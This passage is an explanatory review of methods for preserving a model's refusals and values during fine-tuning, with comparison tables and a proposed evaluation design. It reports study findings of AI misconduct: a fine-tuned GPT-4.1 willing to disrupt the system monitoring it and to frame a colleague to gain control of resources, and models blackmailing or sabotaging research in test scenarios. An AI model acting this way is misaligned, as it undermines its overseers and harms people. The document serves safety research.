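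*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite result for BERT, a similar model. Average forgetting was 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still had higher final average accuracy, at 64.5% against 59.5%, because LoRA had learned the tasks less well to begin with.

### Combining an adapter with a penalty

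A developer can add a penalty to make an adapter preserve more of the model's earlier behaviour. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies an EWC-like penalty to the adapter's weights, with importance scores estimated on surrogate datasets. The penalty improved performance on earlier tasks by about four percentage points compared with plain LoRA, and a broader range of surrogate data worked better. This is some evidence that importance scores don't have to come from the original data, though the result is about capabilities rather than refusals.

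An adapter also reduces the memory needed for KL anchoring, since switching it off gives the original model's probabilities. The developer runs each batch once with the adapter off and once with it on, and only the second run needs gradients. Full fine-tuning would require a separate copy of the original model, which takes up about 16 GB of memory for 8 billion 16-bit weights. Saving the probabilities in advance is no easier, because each position takes roughly 0.26 MB with Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a million tokens would take about 260 GB.

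The adapter has to stay unmerged for this to work. If the developer has already merged an adapter from an earlier task, switching off the current one restores the model as it was after that task, and the penalty will preserve any damage already done.

Biderman and colleagues mention a suggestion that LoRA could replace the KL penalty because it keeps a model's output closer to the original model's. Kaczér and colleagues' experiments on emergent misalignment are evidence against this, because they used adapters in every model and still needed the penalty to prevent most of the misalignment.

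## How do the methods compare under the same conditions?

Most studies of these methods test one against a few others, in a setting its inventors chose. *Unforgotten Safety*, by Alssum and colleagues, compares seven methods using the same training and tests. The best performers reuse the original model's safety training examples, which an outside developer doesn't have. The methods compare differently from the published ranking when the results are sorted by the data each one needs.

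### One safety training, three tasks

Alssum and colleagues did the safety training of the base models themselves, so they knew which data the refusals came from. They used 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful requests with detailed refusals and half harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 grade-school mathematics problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python tasks. Every run used a rank-8 adapter, a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ and three passes through the data. They averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over three sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

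Learning without Forgetting, the precursor of KL anchoring, matches the original model's outputs on the new task's prompts. MagMax merges weights after training. For each weight, it keeps the larger of the changes from safety training and task training, so it also needs the base model. The last three methods in the table store safety examples. DER matches the original model's outputs on them, A-GEM removes the part of each update that conflicts with them, and Refresh Learning trains on them again.

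These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B after training on harmless data. All figures are percentages.

| Information needed | Method | Mathematics: ASR | Mathematics: score | Sentiment: ASR | Sentiment: score | Code: ASR | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights and task data | Ordinary adapter training | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Original weights and task data | Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
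| The same, plus the base model | MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| Fisher values from the safety data | EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Safety examples | DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Safety examples | A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Safety examples | Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |

The ordinary training in the first row uses a low-rank adapter with no other protection, so 66.0% is the score for adapters alone. The three methods that use stored examples kept the ASR below 2% on every task. Among the methods an outsider could use, Learning without Forgetting was clearly the safest, but it had the lowest mathematics score.

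The differences in mathematics scores are less certain than those in safety. The test has 500 problems, so DER's loss of 2.8 points is 14 problems, or about one standard error. Learning without Forgetting's loss of 4.4 points is 22 problems, which is still not conclusive.

The model solved 14 of the 164 code problems with EWC and 34 with ordinary training, a gap too large to blame on chance. On mathematics, EWC barely hindered learning but left the ASR high, at 44.8%. If the penalty had the same strength on both tasks, it was too strong for code and too weak for mathematics.

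The table assumes that Alssum and colleagues calculated the Fisher values from the safety data, which they had. Their list of training settings omits the calculation method and the penalty strength. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that such omissions are common and that the usual calculation is even cruder than the empirical Fisher. One possible shortcut is to square the average gradient of a batch instead of averaging the squared gradients. If two examples give a weight gradients of +2 and −2, the shortcut assigns that weight an importance of 0 instead of 4, and EWC leaves it unprotected.

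EWC can do much better with other settings. In *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026), EWC with a penalty strength of λ = 10⁷ raised the accuracy of adapters by an average of 8.9 points across four image datasets. *From Weights to Features* used λ = 100 for its main results with language models. Alssum and colleagues' results therefore count against one version of EWC, and a different λ might have changed its rank.

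### How DER uses stored examples

Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, developed DER for image classifiers. The method keeps a small random sample of past examples and, beside each one, the network's logits. Later training adds a penalty when the current logits differ from the stored ones:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim M}\left[\lVert z-h_\theta(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

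Here M is the store, x is a past example, z is the logits stored for x, h is the current model's logits, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used this penalty in their distillation runs.

Matching logits resists the loss of confident refusals earlier than a KL penalty does. In the earlier example, a model refuses 99.3% of the time, with a refusal logit 5 higher than its compliance logit. If training lowers the refusal logit by 2, the model still refuses 95.3% of the time, and a KL penalty pulls the logit back with only about 1/23 of the force it would exert after a drop of 8, when the model rarely refuses. For DER's squared penalty, the fraction is a quarter. Alssum and colleagues' experiments don't isolate this effect, because DER also used real safety examples.

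DER stores logits, but anyone with the original weights can recompute them for any text. They would lack only the original examples, and DER may not need many. When a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, the attack success rate was 2.3% with 250 stored safety examples and 3.5% with 50. A developer could write or generate 50 examples in an afternoon, though they might not work as well as examples the model had trained on.

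### When part of the data is harmful

Alssum and colleagues also replaced 10% of the task data with harmful requests and harmful answers from BeaverTails. They added two methods that use safety examples: SafeInstr, which mixes them into the task data, and Lisa, which alternates between training on safety data and task data. They measured over-refusal for only some methods, as the average over XSTest and two versions of OR-Bench.

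| Method | Mathematics: ASR | Mathematics: score | Sentiment: ASR | Code: ASR | Over-refusal after mathematics | Over-refusal after code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter training | 76.7 | 22.4 | 78.3 | 86.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4 | 23.0 | 72.4 | 35.5 | – | – |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| DER | 2.3 | 20.8 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
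| A-GEM | 16.6 | 20.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 | – | – |
| SafeInstr | 5.8 | 21.4 | 6.4 | 7.2 | – | – |
| Lisa | 1.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 18.0 | 23.5 |

SafeLoRA, which projects the adapter's update after training, interfered least with learning. It had the best mathematics score, and scored 94.7% on sentiment and 18.3% on code. But its protection varied greatly, and it provided almost none on sentiment.

DER refused many more harmless requests than ordinary training did. Alssum and colleagues suggest that the extra safety data made the model too sensitive. The model may instead have refused that often before fine-tuning, in which case DER preserved its existing behaviour. The results tables don't include the safety-trained model before it learned a task, so they don't show which explanation is right.

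On these figures, Learning without Forgetting looks like the best method, with little harm, little over-refusal and no need for old data. However, its published scores for harmless data and for 10% harmful data are almost identical. All three ASRs are the same, as are the mathematics and sentiment scores, and the code scores differ by a single problem. Scores changed more for every other method that Alssum and colleagues tested in both conditions. In a third table, the mathematics ASR of Learning without Forgetting for harmless data is 2.8% instead of 2.7%.

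The scores might match by coincidence, or someone might have copied one set of results into the wrong table. It matters because of what happened with more harmful data:

| Method | ASR, harmless data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter training | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
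| Lisa | 0.0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |

Alssum and colleagues attribute the collapse at 20% to distillation being difficult when the training data differs greatly from what the original model learned. That may explain why the method fails, but not why it fails so suddenly. On each harmful request, the task loss pushes the model towards the harmful answer and the penalty pushes it towards a refusal, and the balance between the two doesn't depend on the number of harmful requests. More of them could still move the shared weights past a threshold. But if the 10% figure is wrong, the decline may start earlier and be more gradual.

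Results for two other models also suggest that the 2.7% is optimistic. Learning without Forgetting had an ASR of 12.5% on Mistral 7B and 11.1% on Gemma 2B after training on mathematics, apparently with the default of 10% harmful data. It also left Mistral with a mathematics score of 36.6%, compared with 49.8% after ordinary training. DER did better on both models, with an ASR of 7.1% and a mathematics score of 48.2% on Mistral, and 4.0% and 32.6% on Gemma.

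### A second comparison, without stored safety examples

Bach and colleagues tested gradient-based selection against several other methods. They trained released chat models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order, with rank-32 adapters and three random seeds. One of the other methods, O-LoRA, keeps each new adapter in directions perpendicular to the earlier adapters. The table gives averages over the stages of training, and "task" means accuracy on mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension.

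| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: ASR | Qwen2.5 7B: task | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR | Llama 3.1 8B: task | Qwen3 4B: ASR | Qwen3 4B: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter training | 36.7 | 59.1 | 44.2 | 46.5 | 16.6 | 54.2 |
| KL anchoring | 33.5 | 61.0 | 43.6 | 46.4 | 17.8 | 54.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 59.5 | 40.2 | 46.2 | 14.1 | 55.0 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 55.7 | 23.3 | 47.9 | 6.8 | 58.8 |
| Gradient-based selection | 10.2 | 60.9 | 18.3 | 46.4 | 6.0 | 58.1 |

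KL anchoring hardly improved safety here, although Learning without Forgetting, which works in nearly the same way, had cut the ASR from 66.0% to 2.7%. One likely reason is that Bach and colleagues used a weaker penalty. Theirs never lowered task accuracy by more than 0.1 points, while Learning without Forgetting noticeably reduced mathematics performance. A stronger KL penalty might have preserved more refusals, but neither study shows results at several strengths.

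EWC's rank is just as unstable. It halved Qwen2.5's ASR but did little to lower Llama's. On HarmBench, a broader set of attacks, Llama's ASR was 31.0% with EWC and 27.8% without it. Bach and colleagues describe EWC as protecting weights that matter for tasks, so their Fisher values may have come from the earlier tasks instead of safety examples.

*SafeAnchor* provides weaker evidence because its safety score covers more than refusals. Guo and colleagues found that after three tasks, Llama 2 scored 43.6 on safety with ordinary adapters, 52.1 with EWC and 61.3 with SafeLoRA. EWC lowered scores on the new tasks by 3.3 points, and SafeLoRA lowered them by 4.9.

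### The five methods side by side

Neither comparison includes generated replay or freezing chosen layers, so the table below draws on the separate experiments for those two methods. The last column gives a condition in which each method failed, though it may not always fail there.

| Method | Information needed | Extra computation or memory | What it holds fixed | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
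| Freezing weights | Usually 100 to 2,000 prompts to locate the weights | A search before training, then less work per step | The values of the chosen weights | 100 harmful training examples |
| KL anchoring | The original model and some text; the task's own prompts will do | A second run of each batch; a copy of the model, unless it uses an adapter | Output probabilities on that text | New tasks that contradict the original model; 20% harmful data |
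| EWC | Fisher values from the old data, or estimates from substitute prompts | One pass over those prompts; a score and an original value for each protected weight | Weights with high Fisher values, approximately | Mathematics (too little protection) and code (too little learning) |
| Generated replay | Text from the original model; for refusals, usually a list of harmful topics too | Time to generate the text and train on it | Answers or probabilities on the replayed prompts | Over-refusal when it trains on supplied refusals |
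| Low-rank adapter | Nothing beyond the original weights and task data | Less memory than full fine-tuning | The original weights, but not the outputs | 5,000 harmless instructions |

The methods mostly require modest amounts of computation. Kaczér and colleagues report that KL anchoring adds negligible training time, and that mixing in examples takes more computation as the number of examples grows. For most developers, finding suitable prompts and choosing the strength of the penalty will be harder than providing the computation.

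### Why scores from different papers don't form a ranking

Studies of fine-tuning defences usually differ in their models, data and tests, which makes fair comparison difficult, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). Results can differ much more between studies than between methods. Alssum and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 66.0% after training an adapter on grade-school mathematics. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured 6.9% after training an adapter on the same kind of problems and using the same judge.

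The starting model probably explains much of that gap. Alssum and colleagues began with an older base model and 10,000 safety examples, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues began with Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it. The starting model matters even more for methods that copy its behaviour. DER left Mistral with an ASR of 7.1% in *Unforgotten Safety* and 46.7% in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, where the original model had scored 52.1%. DER worked as intended in those experiments, though ranking the methods by ASR would put it near the bottom.

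Different ways of judging safety also give different results. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests with both Llama Guard and a search for refusal phrases, and the two methods conflicted on 9,653 answers, or 10.6%. In most of these cases, Llama Guard rated the answer safe although the search found no refusal phrase. The choice of test requests can also reverse a conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that, after mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

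The studies also differ in their training settings and amount of training. Kim and colleagues' gentler settings alone improved Llama 2's safety more than some defences do. Alssum and colleagues' mathematics runs made about 3,000 weight updates, while some adapter runs in *When Safety Routing Breaks* made at most 20.

A method can also look safe because the model has learned little. Vishnubhotla and colleagues show this with SafeLoRA on Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary adapter raised the model's mathematics score from 45.9% to 68.5%. The most accurate SafeLoRA model scored 67.8% and gave harmful answers to 3.2% of requests, while the safest scored 49.7% and gave harmful answers to 2.5%. Reporting only the safest model's rate of harmful answers would make SafeLoRA look slightly better but hide the loss of most of the gain in mathematics.

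### Designing a strictly data-free comparison

A comparison for developers without the original data should start from released chat models, including a permissive one such as Mistral 7B and a cautious one such as Llama 3 8B. It should also include a model with public alignment data, such as OLMo 2, so that researchers can run ordinary replay as a benchmark. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) provides shared code for the datasets, methods and tests in such experiments.

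Each method would get only the original weights and the new task's examples. The comparison would include full fine-tuning at several learning rates, adapters, KL anchoring on the task's prompts, an equal penalty on all weight changes, and freezing a block of layers chosen in advance. It could also include EWC with Fisher values estimated from the task's prompts, though these will probably be poor. Generated replay would form a separate group because it adds text from the original model. For that group, researchers would count the compute used for generation and forbid outside safety classifiers and lists of harmful topics.

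Tuning can also bring in outside information. A researcher who tries five values of the penalty weight λ and keeps the one with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) has used harmful requests to choose it. A stricter rule would use only the new task, for example by choosing the largest λ that lowers accuracy on held-out task examples by no more than one point. Publishing the results for every λ would show whether a failure came from the method or from the rule for choosing λ.

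Researchers would then compare the methods at equal accuracy on the new task, with the same number of updates and several random seeds. They would measure ASR, over-refusal and earlier abilities in both the original and the fine-tuned model, and count a change in either direction as a failure to preserve. They would also check whether the two models refuse the same requests, since some changes could cancel out in the averages. To guard against the measurement problems described above, they would use two judges and check for incoherent answers.

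The choice of tasks also matters. Mathematics and everyday instructions would test ordinary use, and arithmetic with altered symbols would test whether a method still allows learning that contradicts the original model. Separate runs with 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% harmful data would check whether Learning without Forgetting works until the harmful share reaches 10% and then fails abruptly. This method deserves the closest attention because its 2.7% is the best strictly data-free result so far, yet Bach and colleagues' nearly identical penalty had almost no effect.

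## Do these methods preserve values or only refusals?

Most tests of these methods count how often a model answers harmful requests. This doesn't measure other things developers train models to do, such as being honest, weighing competing interests and giving advice that serves the person asking. A few recent studies have measured other effects of fine-tuning, but KL anchoring is the only one of the five methods with results on several of these wider measures.

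### Refusals, opinions, personality and choices

A refusal test covers harms that someone has already listed, such as malware or fraud. Researchers can also measure a model's stated opinions on topics such as immigration. They can measure its personality too, usually by how readily it agrees with statements typical of a trait. A fourth kind of test examines the model's choices in situations its alignment training did not cover, such as an office scenario where it could disable its own monitoring.

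A model's advice on moral questions can change while its refusal rate stays the same. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on thousands of letters from its personnel department, most of which advise people to settle problems quietly. A nurse then asks the model whether to report a friend who gave a patient the wrong dose and hid the mistake. The original model recommended reporting in 90 of 100 answers, and the fine-tuned one does so in 40. Both refuse the same 98 of 100 harmful requests, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 2% before and after fine-tuning.

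Replaying refusals would not prevent this, because the model still gives those refusals and the replay loss has almost nothing to correct. A KL penalty on harmful requests would stay near zero for the same reason. A penalty on the personnel letters would limit the change, but it would also make it harder for the model to learn the style of advice that the company wanted.

### Where a model's opinions come from

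Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traced how a model's opinions change during post-training. They treat values as something hidden that shows up in stances, the positions a model takes in its answers. Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries had written. The model answers each question five times. GPT-4o then gives each answer y a probability of supporting, opposing or staying neutral on the topic T, and the average over questions x is the model's value on that topic:

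$$v_\theta(T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in X_T,\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,p(s\mid x,y,T)\,\big]_{s\,\in\,\{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}}$$

Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 92% of the time.

In one study, base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families had all their weights trained on one of two instruction datasets. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged (+0.01) and raised support for immigration by 0.15. The models had largely picked up the stances in the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Scores on MMLU and other capability tests did not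 fall, so those tests did not reveal the change in opinions.

Preference training on two popular datasets changed the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers usually taking the same position and differing in style or length, so raising the probability of one over the other does little to favour either side. They call the resulting drift minimal, but some of their figures show larger changes. The table shows how much training on one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, changed the probability of a supportive answer. PPO is reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty, DPO learns from pairs of answers relative to a reference model, and SimPO learns from pairs without a reference model.

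| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

SimPO's shift on immigration is larger than the one Llama got from supervised training on Alpaca.

To test the algorithms on data that does contain clear disagreement, the researchers generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they rewarded support, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO did not change it, and rewarding opposition moved it by only −0.02. A weaker KL penalty let PPO shift stances further.

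This tests KL anchoring on opinions rather than refusals, and the penalty kept the opinions from changing. But the training was meant to change them, so the model also failed to learn what it was being taught, much as models failed to learn altered arithmetic under KL anchoring. DPO also refers back to the original model, yet models trained with it still moved a long way, so the strength of the anchor matters more than whether there is one.

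The largest shifts occurred during supervised fine-tuning, which is the step an outside developer repeats. Fine-tuning a chat model on Alpaca would plausibly pull its opinions towards Alpaca's too, but Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned base models, whose stances may be easier to move. They also suggest that WildChat models are neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers in the style of a refusal. Their measure could therefore give the same score to a model that declines to discuss immigration and one that sets out both sides fairly, although users would notice the difference.

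### Training on facts can shift values too

A model's opinions can apparently drift even when the new data contains none. In *VISA*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of different sizes on mathematics, medicine or law, then scored their answers on four dimensions of values using a method based on international surveys. One scale in these surveys runs from traditional to secular values. The scores shifted sharply. The researchers attribute this to biases hidden in the training data, but they present the result as motivation for their method and do not isolate the cause. A change in the form of the answers could explain some of the shift, since a model trained on mathematics may give shorter or blunter replies to a survey question.

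One remedy leaves the original model frozen and passes its answers to a second model, which rewrites them to express chosen values. A detector scores the original answer on the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and benevolence. A translator turns an instruction such as "more focused on tradition" into changes in those scores, which are added to the original scores to set the rewriter's target. The rewriter's training reward adds a term for matching the target values to a term for keeping the facts of the original answer.

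The rewriter, built on Qwen3 4B, scored 0.87 for factual consistency, compared with 0.84 for the best prompted commercial model. Training raised its match to the target values from 0.67 to 0.71. Gemini 3 Pro matched the values slightly better, at 0.75 to 0.76, but its factual consistency fell as low as 0.49 with detailed instructions.

This design avoids forgetting by never training the original model, so it does not help a developer who needs that model to learn a new task. It also aims at values that somebody specifies. A developer could instead score the original model's answer and rewrite the fine-tuned model's answer to match. But ten scores would not capture much of what makes advice good, and rewriting text does not change what an AI agent does with its tools.

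### Personality and refusals can move separately

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives while keeping the data, models and use of low-rank adapters the same. The models were trained on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. Besides the attack success rate (ASR), the study measured how far each model endorsed the "Dark Triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

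At small token budgets, the objectives gave similar results. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, endorsement of the traits rose clearly with ordinary supervised training, DPO and inoculation prompting. Endorsement showed no statistically significant rise at any budget with KL anchoring or with ORPO, which combines supervised training with a term that favours one answer over another. Of these two, a developer who has only the original weights and the new task can use only KL anchoring, because the safe and unsafe answers that ORPO compares are safety data.

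The table shows the personality results alongside the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B after training on grade-school mathematics. The ASR is averaged over all attacks and budgets, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Objective | ASR | Rise in Dark Triad traits at large budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 8.5% ± 1.2 | Clear |
| DPO | 9.1% ± 1.3 | Clear |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% ± 1.4 | Clear |
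| ORPO | 6.8% ± 1.0 | Not significant |
| KL anchoring | 11.5% ± 1.6 | Not significant |

On mathematics, KL anchoring had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of all six objectives, though Vennemeyer and colleagues say in their abstract that it substantially reduces both kinds of damage. Their support for that claim comes mainly from individual attacks at larger budgets, where ASR rose more slowly with KL anchoring than with ordinary training. On the other three subjects, every objective had an average ASR between 10.8% and 12.4%, and the intervals overlap too much to rank them. KL anchoring was also the only data-free method that kept personality steady, so a developer who looked only at the mathematics ASR would have rejected it despite that advantage.

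The personality result also needs some caution, because a rise that is not significant can still be real. The rise with KL anchoring should be compared with the rise without it. Vennemeyer and colleagues also report smaller capability gains with the penalty, so some of the stability may come from the model learning less. The formula in their paper subtracts the KL penalty from the loss, which would reward the model for moving away from the original. This is presumably a printing error, since a model trained that way would be unlikely to have stayed close.

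### Replaying a model's descriptions of itself

The best evidence for replay beyond refusals comes from Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, which contains nothing dangerous, and measured four things:

- errors on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods
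- misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions
- willingness to disrupt a system that monitors the model
- willingness to frame a human colleague in order to gain more control over company resources

All four got worse, and their average rose from 0.03 to 0.49. Training on odd tastes in art changed how the model acted in office scenarios, and a test of harmful requests might not reveal that change.

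The researchers then mixed the model's self-reports, which are its answers to questions about its own nature, into the training data. The questions came from an existing dataset on AI systems that claim to be conscious. Self-reports reduced misalignment more than harmless instruction data did, in mixtures from 1% to 33%. They also reduced it more than inoculation prompting did. Self-reports and inoculation prompting helped on mostly different measures, and combining them worked best. The model still learned the unpopular tastes, so the combination had not simply blocked learning. At the highest proportion, the self-reports made the training set 50% larger.

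This is in effect generated replay with unusual prompts, and it suits developers who don't have access even to the model's weights. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for example, let the researchers supply data but didn't let them freeze layers or add a penalty to the loss.

Tagade and colleagues conclude that self-reports protect the model's character, but a simpler explanation is that the self-reports resemble the test. One of the test's eight open-ended questions asks for the model's thoughts about humans and AIs, and a reflective answer about itself is closer to that than an ordinary instruction. Mixing in the original model's answers to open-ended questions on other subjects would help show which explanation is right. The comparison also covers only one model and one dataset.

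In the same study, a model trained on self-reports written by a misaligned model became at least as misaligned as one trained directly on the bad data. This is another reason to sample replay text only from the original model.

### Evidence from training values in the first place

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on whether value training carries over to new situations. That work studied how to instill values with full access to the data, rather than how to preserve them without it, but it is relevant to what a substitute for the data would need to contain.

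Kutasov and colleagues studied scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When they had the model write answers that also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger dataset of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

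Training on a quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, worked as well as training on the test-like scenarios and used one twenty-eighth of the text. It also improved results on a broader audit, where the test-like scenarios had not helped. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer in the advice dataset to fit Anthropic's constitution, and leaving out that step raised misconduct from about 1% to 19%.

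In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning tasks were aimed at harmlessness, so this does not show that the values would survive fine-tuning on 10,000 insurance claims.

Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' account, since their first attempt had this problem and they designed their later datasets to fix it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, got more encouraging results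 when they had AI agents devise training to fix ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits over several turns of conversation.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show why good behaviour on familiar cases is not enough to tell whether a model's values were preserved. They trained models on documents about different sets of intended values, then gave them identical alignment training. Depending on the documents, the models could generalise to different values in new situations.

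This suggests that replayed refusals are a poor substitute for value training when the original data is unavailable. A better replay set would include the original model's advice on difficult situations, with its reasons, though nobody has yet compared refusals with reasoned advice as replay data for preserving values.

### How widely each method has been tested

| Method | Widest test | Result |
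|---|---|---|
| Freezing weights | Refusals, harmful answers and capabilities | No measure of values |
| KL anchoring | Open-ended questions, political stances and Dark Triad traits | Less drift on all three, sometimes with less learning |
| EWC | A score combining refusals with truthfulness and social bias | Better than plain adapters, but the score does not separate values from refusals |
| Generated replay | Truthfulness, open-ended questions and two office scenarios | Less misalignment, for one model and one dataset |
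| Low-rank adapters | Open-ended questions and Dark Triad traits | Values drifted with adapters alone |

The evidence for KL anchoring comes from three different settings. In the main comparison of defences against emergent misalignment, models were trained on bad answers. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, the reward was meant to change opinions. Only Vennemeyer and colleagues tested KL anchoring's effect on values after ordinary harmless training, the usual situation for a developer. They measured values with a personality questionnaire.

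The studies behind the last row used adapters in every run, so they do not show whether full fine-tuning would have changed values more. *Selective Generalization* also tests more than refusals. It trained Qwen3 8B on harmful medical advice and compared how well several methods confined the bad behaviour to medicine. It used about 300 substitute examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, so, like most such tests, it was not strictly data-free.

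### What a test of retained values would contain

A test of retention has to compare the fine-tuned model with the original, question by question. As with refusals, averages can hide large changes. Suppose the original model supports one immigration policy in 80% of its answers and a second in 20%, and fine-tuning swaps the two. Average support on the topic is 50% both times, so the stance measure in *Value Drifts* would record no drift. A better measure takes the distance between the two models' stances on each of n questions and then averages:

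$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\big|\,p_{\text{new}}(s\mid x)-p_{0}(s\mid x)\,\big|$$

In the example, D is 0.6.

Two sets of answers from the same model will also differ somewhat because of random sampling. If a model supports a policy half the time, the share of supportive answers differs by about 0.25 on average between two sets of five answers, and by about 0.06 between two sets of 100. Researchers should therefore sample the original model twice and use the distance between the two sets as the baseline.

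The questions would cover disputed opinions, advice on moral dilemmas like the nurse's, and scenarios in which the model acts on its own. Refusals would be counted separately from neutral answers. For dilemmas, judges would compare the reasons as well as the recommendation, since a model that advises reporting the error to protect the patient and one that advises it to avoid a lawsuit may disagree on the next case. Written reasons may become less complete as models improve. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so tests of what the model does should count for more than its explanations. Preserving a direction in the activations would not be enough either, because similarity to the original refusal direction turned out to predict safety poorly.

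Evaluators should also ask the same question in several settings. Kutasov and colleagues found more misconduct when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which matters to any company that gives a model its own brand name. Tagade and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code described itself normally except when the prompt asked for a reply in the form of a Python string.

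Evaluations should report each measure separately, because one can improve while another worsens. Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on correct financial advice to protect it before some of their harmful training runs. The model was then less willing to disrupt its monitor than one without that protection, but it made more errors on TruthfulQA. Developers should also set aside some test scenarios that they don't use for replay or for choosing the penalty strength. If a developer generates advice on dilemmas for replay and then tests the model on similar dilemmas, a good score may show only that the model still handles the kinds of cases it was trained on.
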